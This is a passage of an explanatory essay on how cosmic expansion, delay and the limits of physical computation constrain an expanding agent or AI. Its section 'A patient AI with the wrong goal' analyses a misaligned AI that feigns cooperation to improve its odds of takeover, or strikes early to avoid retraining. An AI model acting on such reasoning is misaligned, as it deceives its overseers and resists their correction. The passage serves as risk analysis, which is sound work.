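If expansion is faster than about 26 per cent of light speed, colonies in most of the settled volume can never send a signal home. Near light speed, this is true of seven-eighths of the volume. Olson compares settling the region that is out of contact to colonizing the inside of a black hole. Faster expansion does increase the number of colonies in contact, but it increases the number out of contact much more.

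Nearby colonies could exchange messages with home for a long time. Olson calculates that home and NGC 300, a galaxy about 6 million light years away, could exchange about 2,770 successive messages, while home and a supercluster 230 million light years away could exchange about 70. These are upper limits, because a message sent at the last possible moment would take infinitely long to arrive, and the expansion of the universe would stretch its light until it was undetectable.

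### Bringing matter home

Sending matter home is much harder than sending a message. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković imagine turning part of a galaxy's mass into rocket exhaust to push the rest back against the expansion of the universe. Even a perfect rocket, with exhaust moving at the speed of light, would deliver only 58 per cent of a mass receding at half the speed of light, and a third of one receding at 80 per cent of it.

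An agent that travelled outward at the speed of light could bring back 7.7 per cent of the reachable mass, or about 2,700 times the mass of a typical supercluster. The figure would be 35 per cent if it could start sending mass back from everywhere today, but everything will be receding faster by the time it gets there. The 7.7 per cent estimate is optimistic because it assumes that dark matter and thin gas can serve as fuel and ignores the need to brake on arrival. Without that fuel, the amount brought back falls about a hundredfold.

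The agent could instead turn matter into light and beam it home. According to the paper, only half the energy can go inwards, because the beam's push must be balanced by an equal push outwards, and expansion weakens the beam on the way. In a rough calculation where distances double at a steady rate, a beam from a galaxy at distance D arrives with a fraction (R − 2D)/(R − D) of its energy, where R is the distance to the horizon. This fraction is two-thirds for a galaxy a quarter of the way to the horizon and zero for one halfway there. Across all galaxies, about 4.6 per cent of the energy in the affectable universe would arrive, or 2.3 per cent once the inward half is taken. Any time spent dismantling a galaxy lowers this further.

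*Life Versus Dark Energy* (Hooper, 2018) considers a more modest project, in which an advanced civilization surrounds stars with collectors and uses their light to propel them home to the Local Group. Stars much heavier than the Sun burn out before they arrive, and those below about a fifth of its mass are too dim to outrun the expansion. At a top speed of 10 per cent of the speed of light, suitable stars could come from up to about 160 million light years away, a region that is only a millionth of the affectable volume. Even so, Hooper estimates that the Local Group would have several thousand times more starlight 30 billion years from now than it would otherwise. He leaves open how to turn nearly all of a star's light into motion, and simple mirrors would provide far too little thrust.

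In *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, Loeb (2018) replies that gravity has already gathered matter into clusters. The Virgo cluster, about 50 million light years away, holds as much matter as a thousand Milky Ways, and expansion won't pull it apart. It also contains the small, dim stars that Hooper's method would leave behind, which can shine for up to ten trillion years. A civilization could move there. That works for an agent that needs a lot of matter in any one place, but not for one that has to protect a particular planet.

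### Goals with and without a home

These limits affect different goals very differently:

| What the goal counts | Where useful resources lie | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Results anywhere | The whole affectable universe | About 20 billion galaxies |
| Reports or answers received at home | Within the halfway line | About 2 billion galaxies |
| Matter or energy delivered home | Mostly well within the halfway line | Roughly 2 to 8% of what is reachable |
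| One project whose parts stay in contact forever | A single bound cluster | About 1,000 galaxies |

A paperclip maker could belong in either of the first two rows. If it wants paperclips to exist, a paperclip beyond the halfway line is as good as one on Earth. If it wants to maximize the count in its own inventory, that paperclip is worthless, because no record of it can ever arrive. The AI would behave the same way in a factory under either goal, and the difference would matter only once it could launch probes.

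Olson applies his limit to Bostrom's superintelligence that cares only about its home planet. The superintelligence gains nothing from gathering resources beyond the halfway line, so it has reason to stop there if going further takes any effort at all. Sending probes further wouldn't help defend the planet either, because by the time a probe reached a galaxy beyond the line, anything leaving that galaxy would be too late to reach home.

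An eighth of the affectable universe still contains at least 10²⁰ stars. An agent with a linear goal can therefore gain less if it needs results at home, but it can still gain a lot.

Some agents might even value the growing gaps between clusters. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković mention civilizations that would want the gaps as protection from invaders.

### Copies that nobody can correct

To correct a colony, the agent at home has to learn what has gone wrong and send a reply. By Olson's formula, this is possible in at most 3.7 per cent of the affectable universe. Everywhere else, the agent has to get the probe right before launch. It could still broadcast instructions without waiting for reports, and an early broadcast could reach far more colonies, but those instructions couldn't respond to anything the colonies had done.

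Ord warns that a civilization's values might drift until something very different replaced it. Armstrong and Sandberg think their plan limits this risk because it involves so few generations of probes. Each probe flies straight to its galaxy and launches a second wave to the stars there, so as few as two steps separate the original from its last descendants, compared with far more if probes spread in short hops.

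Suppose each copying step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the goal. After two steps, 99.8 per cent of colonies still have the original goal. Reaching the edge in hops of 10 million light years takes about 1,650 steps, and only 19 per cent of the colonies there would still have it. At 99 per cent of light speed, hopping reaches 97 per cent of the volume and direct flights reach 64 per cent, but averaged over all distances, hopping would leave only about 30 per cent of the volume with colonies that keep the original goal. Direct flights would leave far more. If the chance of error were one in a million, hopping would leave more than direct flights.

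This calculation treats errors as independent, but they might not be. A flaw in the original design would be in every copy, however few generations there were. The calculation also leaves out what happens after arrival, when a colony may have trillions of years to change. Good backups can preserve a file for a very long time, but it is much less clear whether they can preserve the aims of a system that keeps learning.

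Olson observes that the expansion would continue even if colonies' goals changed, as long as each colony found its own reason to settle the next galaxy. The original agent might then have started an enormous expansion that did nothing for its goal.

How much that matters to the agent again depends on where the colony is relative to the halfway line. A colony well inside the line can send back ships as well as reports, and might return as a rival, while one beyond it can never harm home, even if its goals change.

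### Would an AI fear its own probes?

The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that this sort of danger could make an AI restrain itself. He models a "jungle" in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones, and a paperclip AI starts out weak. Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specializes in gaining power.

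The paperclip AI then faces the same control problem as its makers. According to Gans, an agent has this problem when the AI it switches on has different interests, wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker hold combined, and is stronger than the agent. A power-gathering AI meets all three conditions. Such an AI would take everything and leave no paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches one on. The paperclip AI can safely use research AIs, which don't gather power, and it gets resources by trade.

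Gans raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that the paperclip AI might be able to give its offspring exactly the goal it wants. He replies that the offspring could never be certain their work was finished, so they might keep resources that the parent wanted for paperclips. The second is that the AI might improve itself directly and keep its goal throughout, and then the argument would fail. Gans says he can't settle in this paper whether that kind of self-improvement is possible.

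A probe is a harder case for the argument than a specialist, because it can be an exact copy of its parent. If the parent wants paperclips to exist anywhere, the copy wants the same thing, and they have no conflict of interest. But if the goal is "as many paperclips as possible under my control", each copy will take "my" to mean itself, so even an exact copy will be a rival to its parent.

Gans's result also depends on the loss being certain. An agent that values resources linearly, holds one galaxy and could gain 4 billion would launch its probes even if it saw a 99.9 per cent chance that they would turn on it and take everything. An agent with a bounded goal, already close to its ceiling, would refuse at a far lower risk. Fear of their own copies therefore mainly restrains agents that already had little reason to expand.

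Distance weakens the deterrent further. An agent that values results wherever they occur could send probes only to galaxies more than halfway to the edge of the reachable region. Those galaxies hold seven-eighths of the reachable resources, and no rival could return from them. Some danger would remain, because a faulty probe might stop early and turn back.

The argument is stronger close to home. Before the first launch, Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs self-copying machines that can dismantle a planet, near everything the agent already has. An agent that couldn't trust such machines would have good reason not to build them. But if it expected somebody else to build them, not building its own would be dangerous too. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization worried about rivals or breakaway groups might send "police probes" to every galaxy first, even if it had no other use for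 them.

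## What does waiting cost?

The affectable universe shrinks every year, so an agent that wants as much of it as possible seems to have a reason to launch its probes immediately. Whether it should hurry depends on how the yearly loss compares with what it could gain from another year of preparation.

### One part in five billion

Light that leaves a year from now has one year less to travel in. Space will hardly have expanded by then, so this light will cover about one comoving light year less, and the affectable radius of 16.5 billion light years shrinks by that much. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the volume shrinks by three times the proportion that the radius does:

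yearly loss = 3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. That still means thousands of stars every second, but the proportion takes a very long time to become noticeable:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

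An agent with a linear goal gains by waiting if the delay raises its chance of success by a larger proportion than it shrinks the resources it can reach. A thousand-year delay shrinks those resources by about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the total. For probes with a 90 per cent chance of working today, that delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance to at least 90.00002 per cent.

Ord says a year's wait would also be worth it if it made the probes faster by one part in 5 billion. By his rule for travel at constant speed, one part in 16.5 billion is enough, because the reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed. The proportions in the table hardly change for slower probes. At half the speed of light, the edge of the reachable region is half as far away and closes in half as fast.

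The galaxies that move out of reach first are the ones a probe would take longest to reach. If an agent delays launch by a million years, the galaxies it can no longer reach all lie within a million light years of the horizon, and even light leaving today would take more than 150 billion years to get to them. An agent that needs results sooner than that loses nothing when those galaxies become unreachable.

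### Lives per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential human lives are lost through delay. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies around our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that the resources around each star could support 10⁴² computing operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. If we count only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

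Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximize the total number of worthwhile lives should put reducing the risk of never expanding ahead of expanding sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of expansion by years or decades. Over a billion years, a 10-million-year delay wastes only 1 per cent of the time. Bostrom therefore argues that cutting the risk of never expanding by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If the only loss counted is the galaxies that cross the horizon, the same cut would justify a delay of about 50 million years.

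According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, writers now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from failed expansion, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from delay.

Waiting makes less sense if the people meant to benefit will die before it ends. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about people already alive has to balance safety against speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models that choice and finds that, for existing people, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. An AI that can copy itself onto new hardware has no such deadline unless its goal contains one.

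### A patient AI with the wrong goal

The same calculation applies to an AI whose goals conflict with ours. Such an AI might want to turn galaxies into paperclips, know that people would stop it if they found out, and have a 50 per cent chance of taking control if it tries today. If a century of cooperation would raise that chance to 60 per cent, waiting increases its expected number of galaxies by a fifth and reduces the number it can reach by less than 2 parts in 100 million. It would even wait 10 million years to raise its chance from 50 to 50.2 per cent.

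So the shrinking horizon would not make such an AI act early. If it expects to be stronger later, decades of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it shares our goals.

An AI might attempt a takeover while it is still weak because waiting could mean losing its chance altogether. If its makers have a 1 per cent chance each year of retraining it, or of replacing it with a system that has other goals, then its expected loss from that risk over a year's wait is about 55 million times its loss from the horizon. Whether people are better off if it acts early depends on how likely the early attempt is to succeed and how likely retraining would have been to remove the goal.

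People would also lose little by waiting. If they spent a century making AI safer before anyone launched a probe, about 1 in 50 million of the galaxies they might eventually want would pass beyond the horizon.

### What burning stars waste

Stars keep burning while an agent waits. Ord estimates that the stars in the affectable universe give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ joules every second. Humanity would take about 10²⁶ years to use that much energy at its present rate.

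The proportion lost depends on what the agent can do with a star. If it can use only the light, a star like the Sun, with about 5 billion years left, loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its remaining value each year. By coincidence, that is about the same as the loss at the horizon. Small, dim stars lose a much smaller proportion, and large, bright ones lose more.

An agent that can extract energy from matter loses far less by waiting. The Sun turns only about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its mass into light each year, and Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass in total. Matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light. If the agent could build a power station that worked this way, a year of unused sunlight would waste about one part in a trillion of the energy the Sun's matter could yield, which is less than a hundredth of the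 loss at the horizon. For such an agent, delay mostly postpones the lives in Bostrom's count, because nearly all the matter that could support them is still there.

### Does discounting stop an expansion?

All of this assumes that the agent values a paperclip ten billion years from now as highly as one today. If the agent instead discounts the future at a rate r per year, a result t years away counts for only e^(−rt) of its full value. Since nothing travels faster than light, the agent's resources can grow no faster than roughly the cube of time, and exponential discounting eventually outpaces that growth. The agent therefore seems bound to stop expanding eventually.

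But Bostrom pointed out that a later launch takes fewer resources as well as collecting fewer. If a probe uses resources worth C and will collect resources worth G, launching it is worthwhile whenever G is larger than C, no matter how late the launch.

Bostrom adds that this holds up to a constant factor. The factor comes from the time τ between paying the cost and receiving the gain, which includes the journey and the work of building something useful on arrival. The gain shrinks by an extra e^(−rτ), so the launch pays only if

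r < ln(G/C) / τ

This condition is easy to meet for stars and very hard to meet for galaxies:

| Target | Time until the gain arrives | Gain divided by cost | Highest discount rate at which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring star | 50 years | 1 billion | 41% a year |
| Galaxy 5 million light years away | 5 million years | 10³⁰ | 0.0014% a year |
| Galaxy a billion light years away | about 1 billion years | 10³⁰ | 0.000007% a year |

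A larger gain justifies only a little more waiting, because the longest worthwhile wait grows with the logarithm of the gain. Even if one gram of material could eventually yield all the matter that probes could ever reach, a billion-year wait would be too long at any discount rate above about 0.000013 per cent a year.

An agent with a discount rate of 1 per cent would therefore value the far side of the Milky Way at practically nothing today, but it would still get there, because each hop from one star to the next would be worth making when the time came. It would then stop near the edge of the galaxy. For a gain of 10³⁰ times the resources spent, it would accept a delay of at most about 6,900 years, and the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small companion galaxy, is about 160,000 light years away. To get any further, it would need stray stars to stop at along the way.

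Discounting also increases the loss from delay. At 1 per cent a year, putting off the whole project for a year loses 1 per cent of its value, compared with the fraction of 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ lost because galaxies move out of reach. An agent with that discount rate would hurry to the nearest stars and ignore the departing galaxies. An agent that does want those galaxies must have a discount rate so low that it would lose little by spending a century preparing.

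### Rivals who leave first

Omohundro's reason for haste was that whoever arrives first can keep others away. If two AIs on the same planet have equally fast probes and one launches a year earlier, it reaches every galaxy a year earlier, and the other may get nothing. For an AI that sees a 10 per cent chance of a rival launching first within a year, waiting that year could reduce what it expects to gain by a tenth. To avoid the wait, it might accept a launch almost 10 per cent less likely to succeed, whereas the horizon alone would justify almost no extra risk.

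A head start is worth much less if the latecomer has faster probes. If a rival leaves at speed v₁ and the agent follows δ years later at a higher speed v₂, both measured as fractions of light speed, the agent overtakes it after

δ / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) light years

If the rival's probes travel at 50 per cent of light speed and the agent's leave a century later at 80 per cent, the agent's probes catch up after 133 light years and can reach everything beyond that first. If the speeds are 99 and 99.9 per cent, they catch up after about 11,000 light years, which is still short compared with the gaps between large galaxies. The rival could send faster probes too. Pre-emption is therefore most dangerous once technology is close to its limits and waiting longer would improve it little.

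### How soon would alien rivals arrive?

Rivals from other planets would probably be much further away. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to estimate how far, starting from the puzzle of why humanity exists so early. The paper assumes that advanced life must pass several "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. With n such steps, the chance of completing them all within time t grows as tⁿ. The paper's middle estimate is n = 6, so a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars will last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun. If planets around them can support life, most advanced life should appear in the distant future, which makes our arrival only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang surprising.

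Their explanation is that newcomers like us have a deadline to appear. Some civilizations, which they call "grabby", expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, prevent newcomers from arising there, and last until another grabby civilization displaces them. If such civilizations will soon fill the universe, anyone who finds themselves in an empty region must have appeared early.

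The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the first, n, from the history of life on Earth. They set the second, the rate at which grabby civilizations appear, by treating today as a typical date for one to begin. They infer the third, the speed of expansion, from the fact that we don't see any of these civilizations. Slowly expanding ones would appear as enormous altered patches in the sky, but fast ones arrive soon after their light does, so few observers see them before they arrive. This suggests that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light.

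On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilization eventually holds between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million galaxies is only about a thousandth of the affectable universe, so an agent in such a universe would meet its neighbours long before it approached the horizon.

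We can use the meeting times to work out how much volume an agent would lose by delaying. Suppose an agent and its neighbour expand towards each other at the same speed and would meet T years from now. If the agent starts a year late, the meeting point moves half a year's travel closer to its home. Its final radius shrinks by a fraction 1/(2T), and its volume by three times that, or 1.5/T. This overstates the loss somewhat, because T is the time until the agent meets its nearest neighbour, and the others are further away.

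If T is 2 billion years, a year's delay loses an agent up to 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its reachable resources, about four times the loss from the horizon. If T is 200 million years, the loss is about 40 times that from the horizon. Even then, a delay of 1,000 years would lose less than one part in 100,000, so distant aliens would give the agent little reason to take risks with its launch.

The numbers depend heavily on the hard-steps assumption, which other researchers have challenged, and on treating humanity as typical of civilizations that might become grabby.

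### A simpler model of a crowded universe

The astronomer David Kipping uses a model without hard steps in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. Every galaxy in the model has the same constant chance per year of starting a wave of self-spreading technology, such as von Neumann probes. The wave moves outward at a fixed speed, and no new observers like us arise in the galaxies it reaches.

Let X be the average number of waves that would have reached a given galaxy by now, counting any that began there. The probability that none has is e^(−X), so the waves have covered half the universe when X is about 0.69. Kipping calculates how few galaxies need to start a wave for this to have happened already:

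| Speed of the wave | Earliest possible start, after the Big Bang | Galaxies that need to have started a wave |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 |
| 10% of light | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million |
| Almost 100% | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion |

The later starting date is deliberately cautious. The oldest rocky planets in Kipping's survey formed 2.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and this date allows another 4.5 billion years, the time Earth took to produce a technological species.

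By the same formula, covering 99.9 per cent of galaxies requires X to be about 6.9, so waves need to start only ten times as often as they would to cover half.

The fact that no such wave has reached us is little evidence that they are rare elsewhere, because we could only have appeared somewhere they had missed. One disputed rule, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to a hypothesis the more observers like us it implies. If observers arise in proportion to the rate at which waves start, their number is proportional to X·e^(−X), where X is proportional to that rate and e^(−X) is the share of galaxies the waves have not reached. This number is greatest when X is 1, at which point the waves have covered 63 per cent of galaxies.

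This is close to the estimate by Hanson and colleagues, although the reasoning differs. But Kipping's model gives no date for an encounter with our neighbours. He warns against extending it into the far future, because it leaves out the decline in star formation and the limited lifetimes of stars.

The waves might also die out on their own. Kowald (2016) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that errors would accumulate in any line of self-replicating probes until the probes broke down, so each civilization's probes would occupy only a small sphere around its home. If he is right, an agent needn't fear distant rivals, but its own star-by-star expansion would fail for the same reason. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would be less vulnerable to these errors because it needs only a few generations of copies.

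### Deciding without knowing who is out there

An agent can't rule out other expanding civilizations just because it sees none in the sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that such civilizations would be easy to see, and argues that machines could spread quietly. Ord describes one way to do it. A civilization could send probes to a galaxy but do nothing visible there until the light could no longer travel beyond the furthest region it would ever settle. Its neighbours would see nothing until its probes reached them.

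Even an unconcealed expansion would give little warning if it was fast. By the time light from its start reaches an observer, a civilization expanding at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance between them, and one expanding at 99 per cent has covered 99 per cent. An agent that waited to see a fast expansion before launching its own would find most of the space between them already occupied.

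An agent could instead assign a probability to having rivals. For example, a 10 per cent chance of neighbours who would meet it in 200 million years raises the expected loss from a year's delay to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, five times the loss from the horizon alone. This estimate treats the neighbours' behaviour as fixed, but they might respond to what the agent does, which is the kind of strategic complication Bostrom warned about. A suspected rival gives an agent a reason to claim galaxies early, but also a reason not to attract attention. Ord's hidden civilization does both by sending its probes straight away and leaving them idle on arrival. A patient agent loses very little from the idle time if starlight is only a small part of the energy it can use.

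## How much computation can matter and energy yield?

An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi, simulate minds or plan a better defence of its planet needs matter and energy to compute with. If one kilogram of matter could do unlimited computing, such an agent would have little reason to gather more. Physics sets a lower limit on the heat a computer gives off and upper limits on its speed and memory.

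### The energy it takes to erase a bit

The limit on heat comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer (1961), in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*. Suppose a computer resets a memory cell to 0, whatever the cell held before. Two different pasts now lead to the same present. But the laws of physics never merge two histories at the level of individual particles, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of the surrounding molecules, as heat. The least heat for each erased bit is

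E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and it falls in proportion to the temperature.

Present-day chips operate far above this limit. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) puts the energy use of a modern transistor at about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, about 35,000 times the limit at 300 K. Living cells come much closer, since making or breaking a strong chemical bond takes about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 56 times the limit.

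Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. A computer that used all of it at 300 K could erase about 4 × 10³⁷ bits a second, and one that used the Sun's whole output could erase about 10⁴⁷. To stay at 300 K, the second computer would have to cover a sphere 1.7 times as wide as Earth's orbit, because a surface at that temperature radiates about 460 watts per square metre. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) applies Landauer's limit to structures like this and suggests that astronomers might see nested ones as cool sources of far-infrared light.

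### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and a computer can calculate without erasing anything. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because the output reveals the input. An AND gate loses information, since an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done using only reversible steps, which lose no information.

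The Toffoli gate is one such step. It takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, which don't change, so the computer can undo the step. A reversible computer keeps its intermediate results until it has copied out the answer, then runs backwards to clear them. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, compares the energy for each step to a loan that the computer takes from a battery and returns afterwards.

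Errors are the exception, because noise sometimes flips a bit, and the computer has to erase the record of the error after correcting it. Reilly and Lloyd show that if each step fails with a small probability ε, correction takes roughly kT × ε ln(1/ε) of energy per step. The total therefore grows with the length of the computation, even if errors are rare. Storing the records instead of erasing them only helps until the memory fills up.

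Even so, a reversible computer that makes one error per trillion steps could take about 24 billion steps for the energy of a single erasure. Using only the sunlight that Earth absorbs, it could take about 10⁴⁸ steps a second, several times as many as a computer that uses the Sun's entire output but erases a bit at every step.

Engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones, but nobody has built anything close to the physical limits. These circuits also waste more energy the faster they run. An agent that wanted both efficiency and speed would run many slow processors in parallel, and would need more matter to build them.

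### Speed and memory

Margolus and Levitin (1998) prove the standard limit on speed in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*. A system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, needs at least h/4E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant. Over a long sequence of such states, each change takes at least about h/2E seconds on average, so one extra joule can add at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second.

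This limit concerns the energy a computer holds, whereas Landauer's concerns the energy it turns into heat. The computer can use the same joule it holds again in the next second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total rate of computation, because each processor then runs more slowly.

The theorem limits how often a system can reach a fully distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that this does not have to limit computing speed, although many physicists have treated it as if it did. In Jordan's design, a quantum computation is spread over many of its steps at once, so advancing by one step changes the system's state only slightly. The system passes through only about three fully distinguishable states however many steps the program has, so the number of steps per second for a given energy can be arbitrarily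 large.

The design needs a clock with at least as many quantum bits as the program has steps. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that a speed limit also depends on how densely information can be packed and how fast signals can travel.

The *Bekenstein bound*, proposed by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, is a limit on packing. A system with total energy E, including the energy in its mass, that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

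2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, that comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

*The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) calls the bound a conjecture and says that whether it holds depends on how we define the energy and the radius. For example, quantum fields confined to a small region can have negative energy, which would break the bound. *How does the entropy/information bound work?* (Bekenstein, 2004) applies it only to complete systems with weak gravity and explains why several supposed counterexamples fail. *The emergence of time* (2019) derives a rigorous version from quantum field theory, using a more careful definition of entropy. These results don't show how to build such a memory.

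The bound on memory grows with a computer's radius, so compressing the computer reduces how much it can store. A kilogram compressed into a black hole could hold only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits. An agent that wants more memory can therefore store more by spreading its matter out.

### One kilogram at the limit

Lloyd combines these limits in an imaginary one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If all its mass were available as energy for computing, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd estimates its memory at about 2 × 10³¹ bits, based on the entropy of hot radiation in the same volume. This is far below the Bekenstein bound.

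The laptop would be a ball of plasma at about 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion and assumes, for the sake of argument, that somebody could control it. Even with that control, the laptop could make no more than one error in 10 billion operations without overheating. Correcting errors at that rate would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun.

Ordinary matter is a more useful guide. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the kilogram would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. At that speed, the reversible computer that used all of Earth's sunlight would need about 100,000 tonnes of matter, roughly the mass of a large aircraft carrier. Energy supply and heat removal would therefore limit a planet's computation long before the number of atoms did.

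### Getting energy out of matter

An agent short of energy can collect more matter or extract more energy from what it has. A kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules in its mass, and most processes release very little of it:

| Method | Share of mass released | Bits erased per kilogram, at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving stars to shine | under 0.1% | under 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Fusing deuterium (heavy hydrogen) | 0.4% | 1.2 × 10³⁵ |
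| Fusing ordinary hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 2.2 × 10³⁵ |
| Dropping matter into a black hole that isn't spinning | 5.7% | 1.8 × 10³⁶ |
| Dropping matter into a black hole at maximum spin | 42% | 1.3 × 10³⁷ |
| Converting all of it | 100% | 3.1 × 10³⁷ |

Matter spiralling towards a black hole heats up and radiates energy until it reaches the last stable orbit, then falls in. Around a black hole with the greatest possible spin, this orbit is so close to the hole that matter can radiate up to 1 − 1/√3, or 42 per cent, of its mass as energy before falling in. Natural black holes probably spin slightly more slowly, which would lower the maximum to around 30 per cent.

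If an agent could feed the Sun's matter into an ideal black hole, it would get as much energy as 1,250 stars like the Sun will give off in the next 5 billion years. An agent that did this throughout one galaxy would get more energy than one that collected only starlight from 400 similar galaxies. An agent could therefore gain energy by improving its technique instead of taking more territory. But the known black holes are all more than a thousand light years away, so unless the agent can make its own, it has to travel to one.

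Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, imagine machines that convert matter entirely into radiation by crushing it into tiny black holes, which evaporate almost instantly. Lloyd says no known technology could compress matter that far.

### A total for the whole future

Krauss and Starkman use this idea to estimate how much computing any civilization could ever do. They assume that dark energy stays constant and that machines spread out at almost the speed of light, turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Under these assumptions, the civilization would receive about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

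They then divide this energy by the minimum needed to process a bit. The event horizon gives off faint radiation at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and a computer can't stay colder than that without using energy to cool itself. At that temperature, the energy would process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. At 300 K, the same energy would erase only about 10⁸⁸ bits.

The total is comparable to Lloyd's estimate, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), of all the computation the observable universe has performed since the Big Bang, if every physical event counts as computation. If computing power doubled every 18 months, growth would still have to stop within 600 years, because going from a single bit to 10¹²⁰ takes only about 400 doublings.

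Krauss and Starkman's limit, which they call universal, applies only to results that reach one place. They estimate that computers that work where they find the matter and send home only the answers would do about a sixth as much computing, because each has to finish before it loses contact. An agent that values computation wherever it happens has no such deadline and could use far more of the matter inside the horizon. The limit also assumes that processing a bit always produces heat, so reversible computers with very low error rates could do much more.

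### Which limit comes first on Earth?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), writing for the research institute Epoch AI, conclude in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that physical limits are very unlikely to stop AI from speeding up economic growth this century. They estimate that physics would allow at least 10⁴⁰ arithmetic operations a year on Earth, enough to simulate 10¹⁷ workers. Even if each worker used as much energy as a person does today, energy use could still grow by three or four orders of magnitude.

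Almost all the energy people use ends up warming the planet, which can lose heat only by radiating it into space. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates that this waste heat would bring Earth to the boiling point of water in 1,000 years if world energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, and in 67 years if it grew by 15 per cent.

The 15 per cent is the recent growth rate of electricity use by data centres, which used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith apply it from the start to all energy use, including cars and steelworks. If only the data centres grow that fast, boiling point is about 106 years away. Even that requires their energy use to grow eight-million-fold without slowing, and the paper lists reasons why growth might slow, such as rising electricity prices and more efficient chips. Smith works for the rocket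 company Blue Origin, which would benefit if computing moved into space.

The heat that computation adds to Earth also depends on its energy source. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, point out that solar and wind power redirect heat that was already arriving, while fossil and nuclear fuels add new heat. But Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it, and if solar panels absorbed that as well, the planet would warm by more than 20 degrees. Zhu and Zhu predict that heat will be the main bottleneck on AI in the coming decades, but they give no figure for how much heat Earth can take, so their argument can't establish when this will happen.

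A more useful figure is the time until waste heat alone would warm Earth by one degree. The heat Earth radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so one degree of warming requires extra heat equal to about 1.4 per cent of absorbed sunlight, or roughly 80 times present energy use. This ignores feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would add to the warming. If energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, with none of the growth coming from sunlight, we would reach that point in about 150 years. If it kept pace with explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu define as 30 per cent a year, we would reach it in 17 years.

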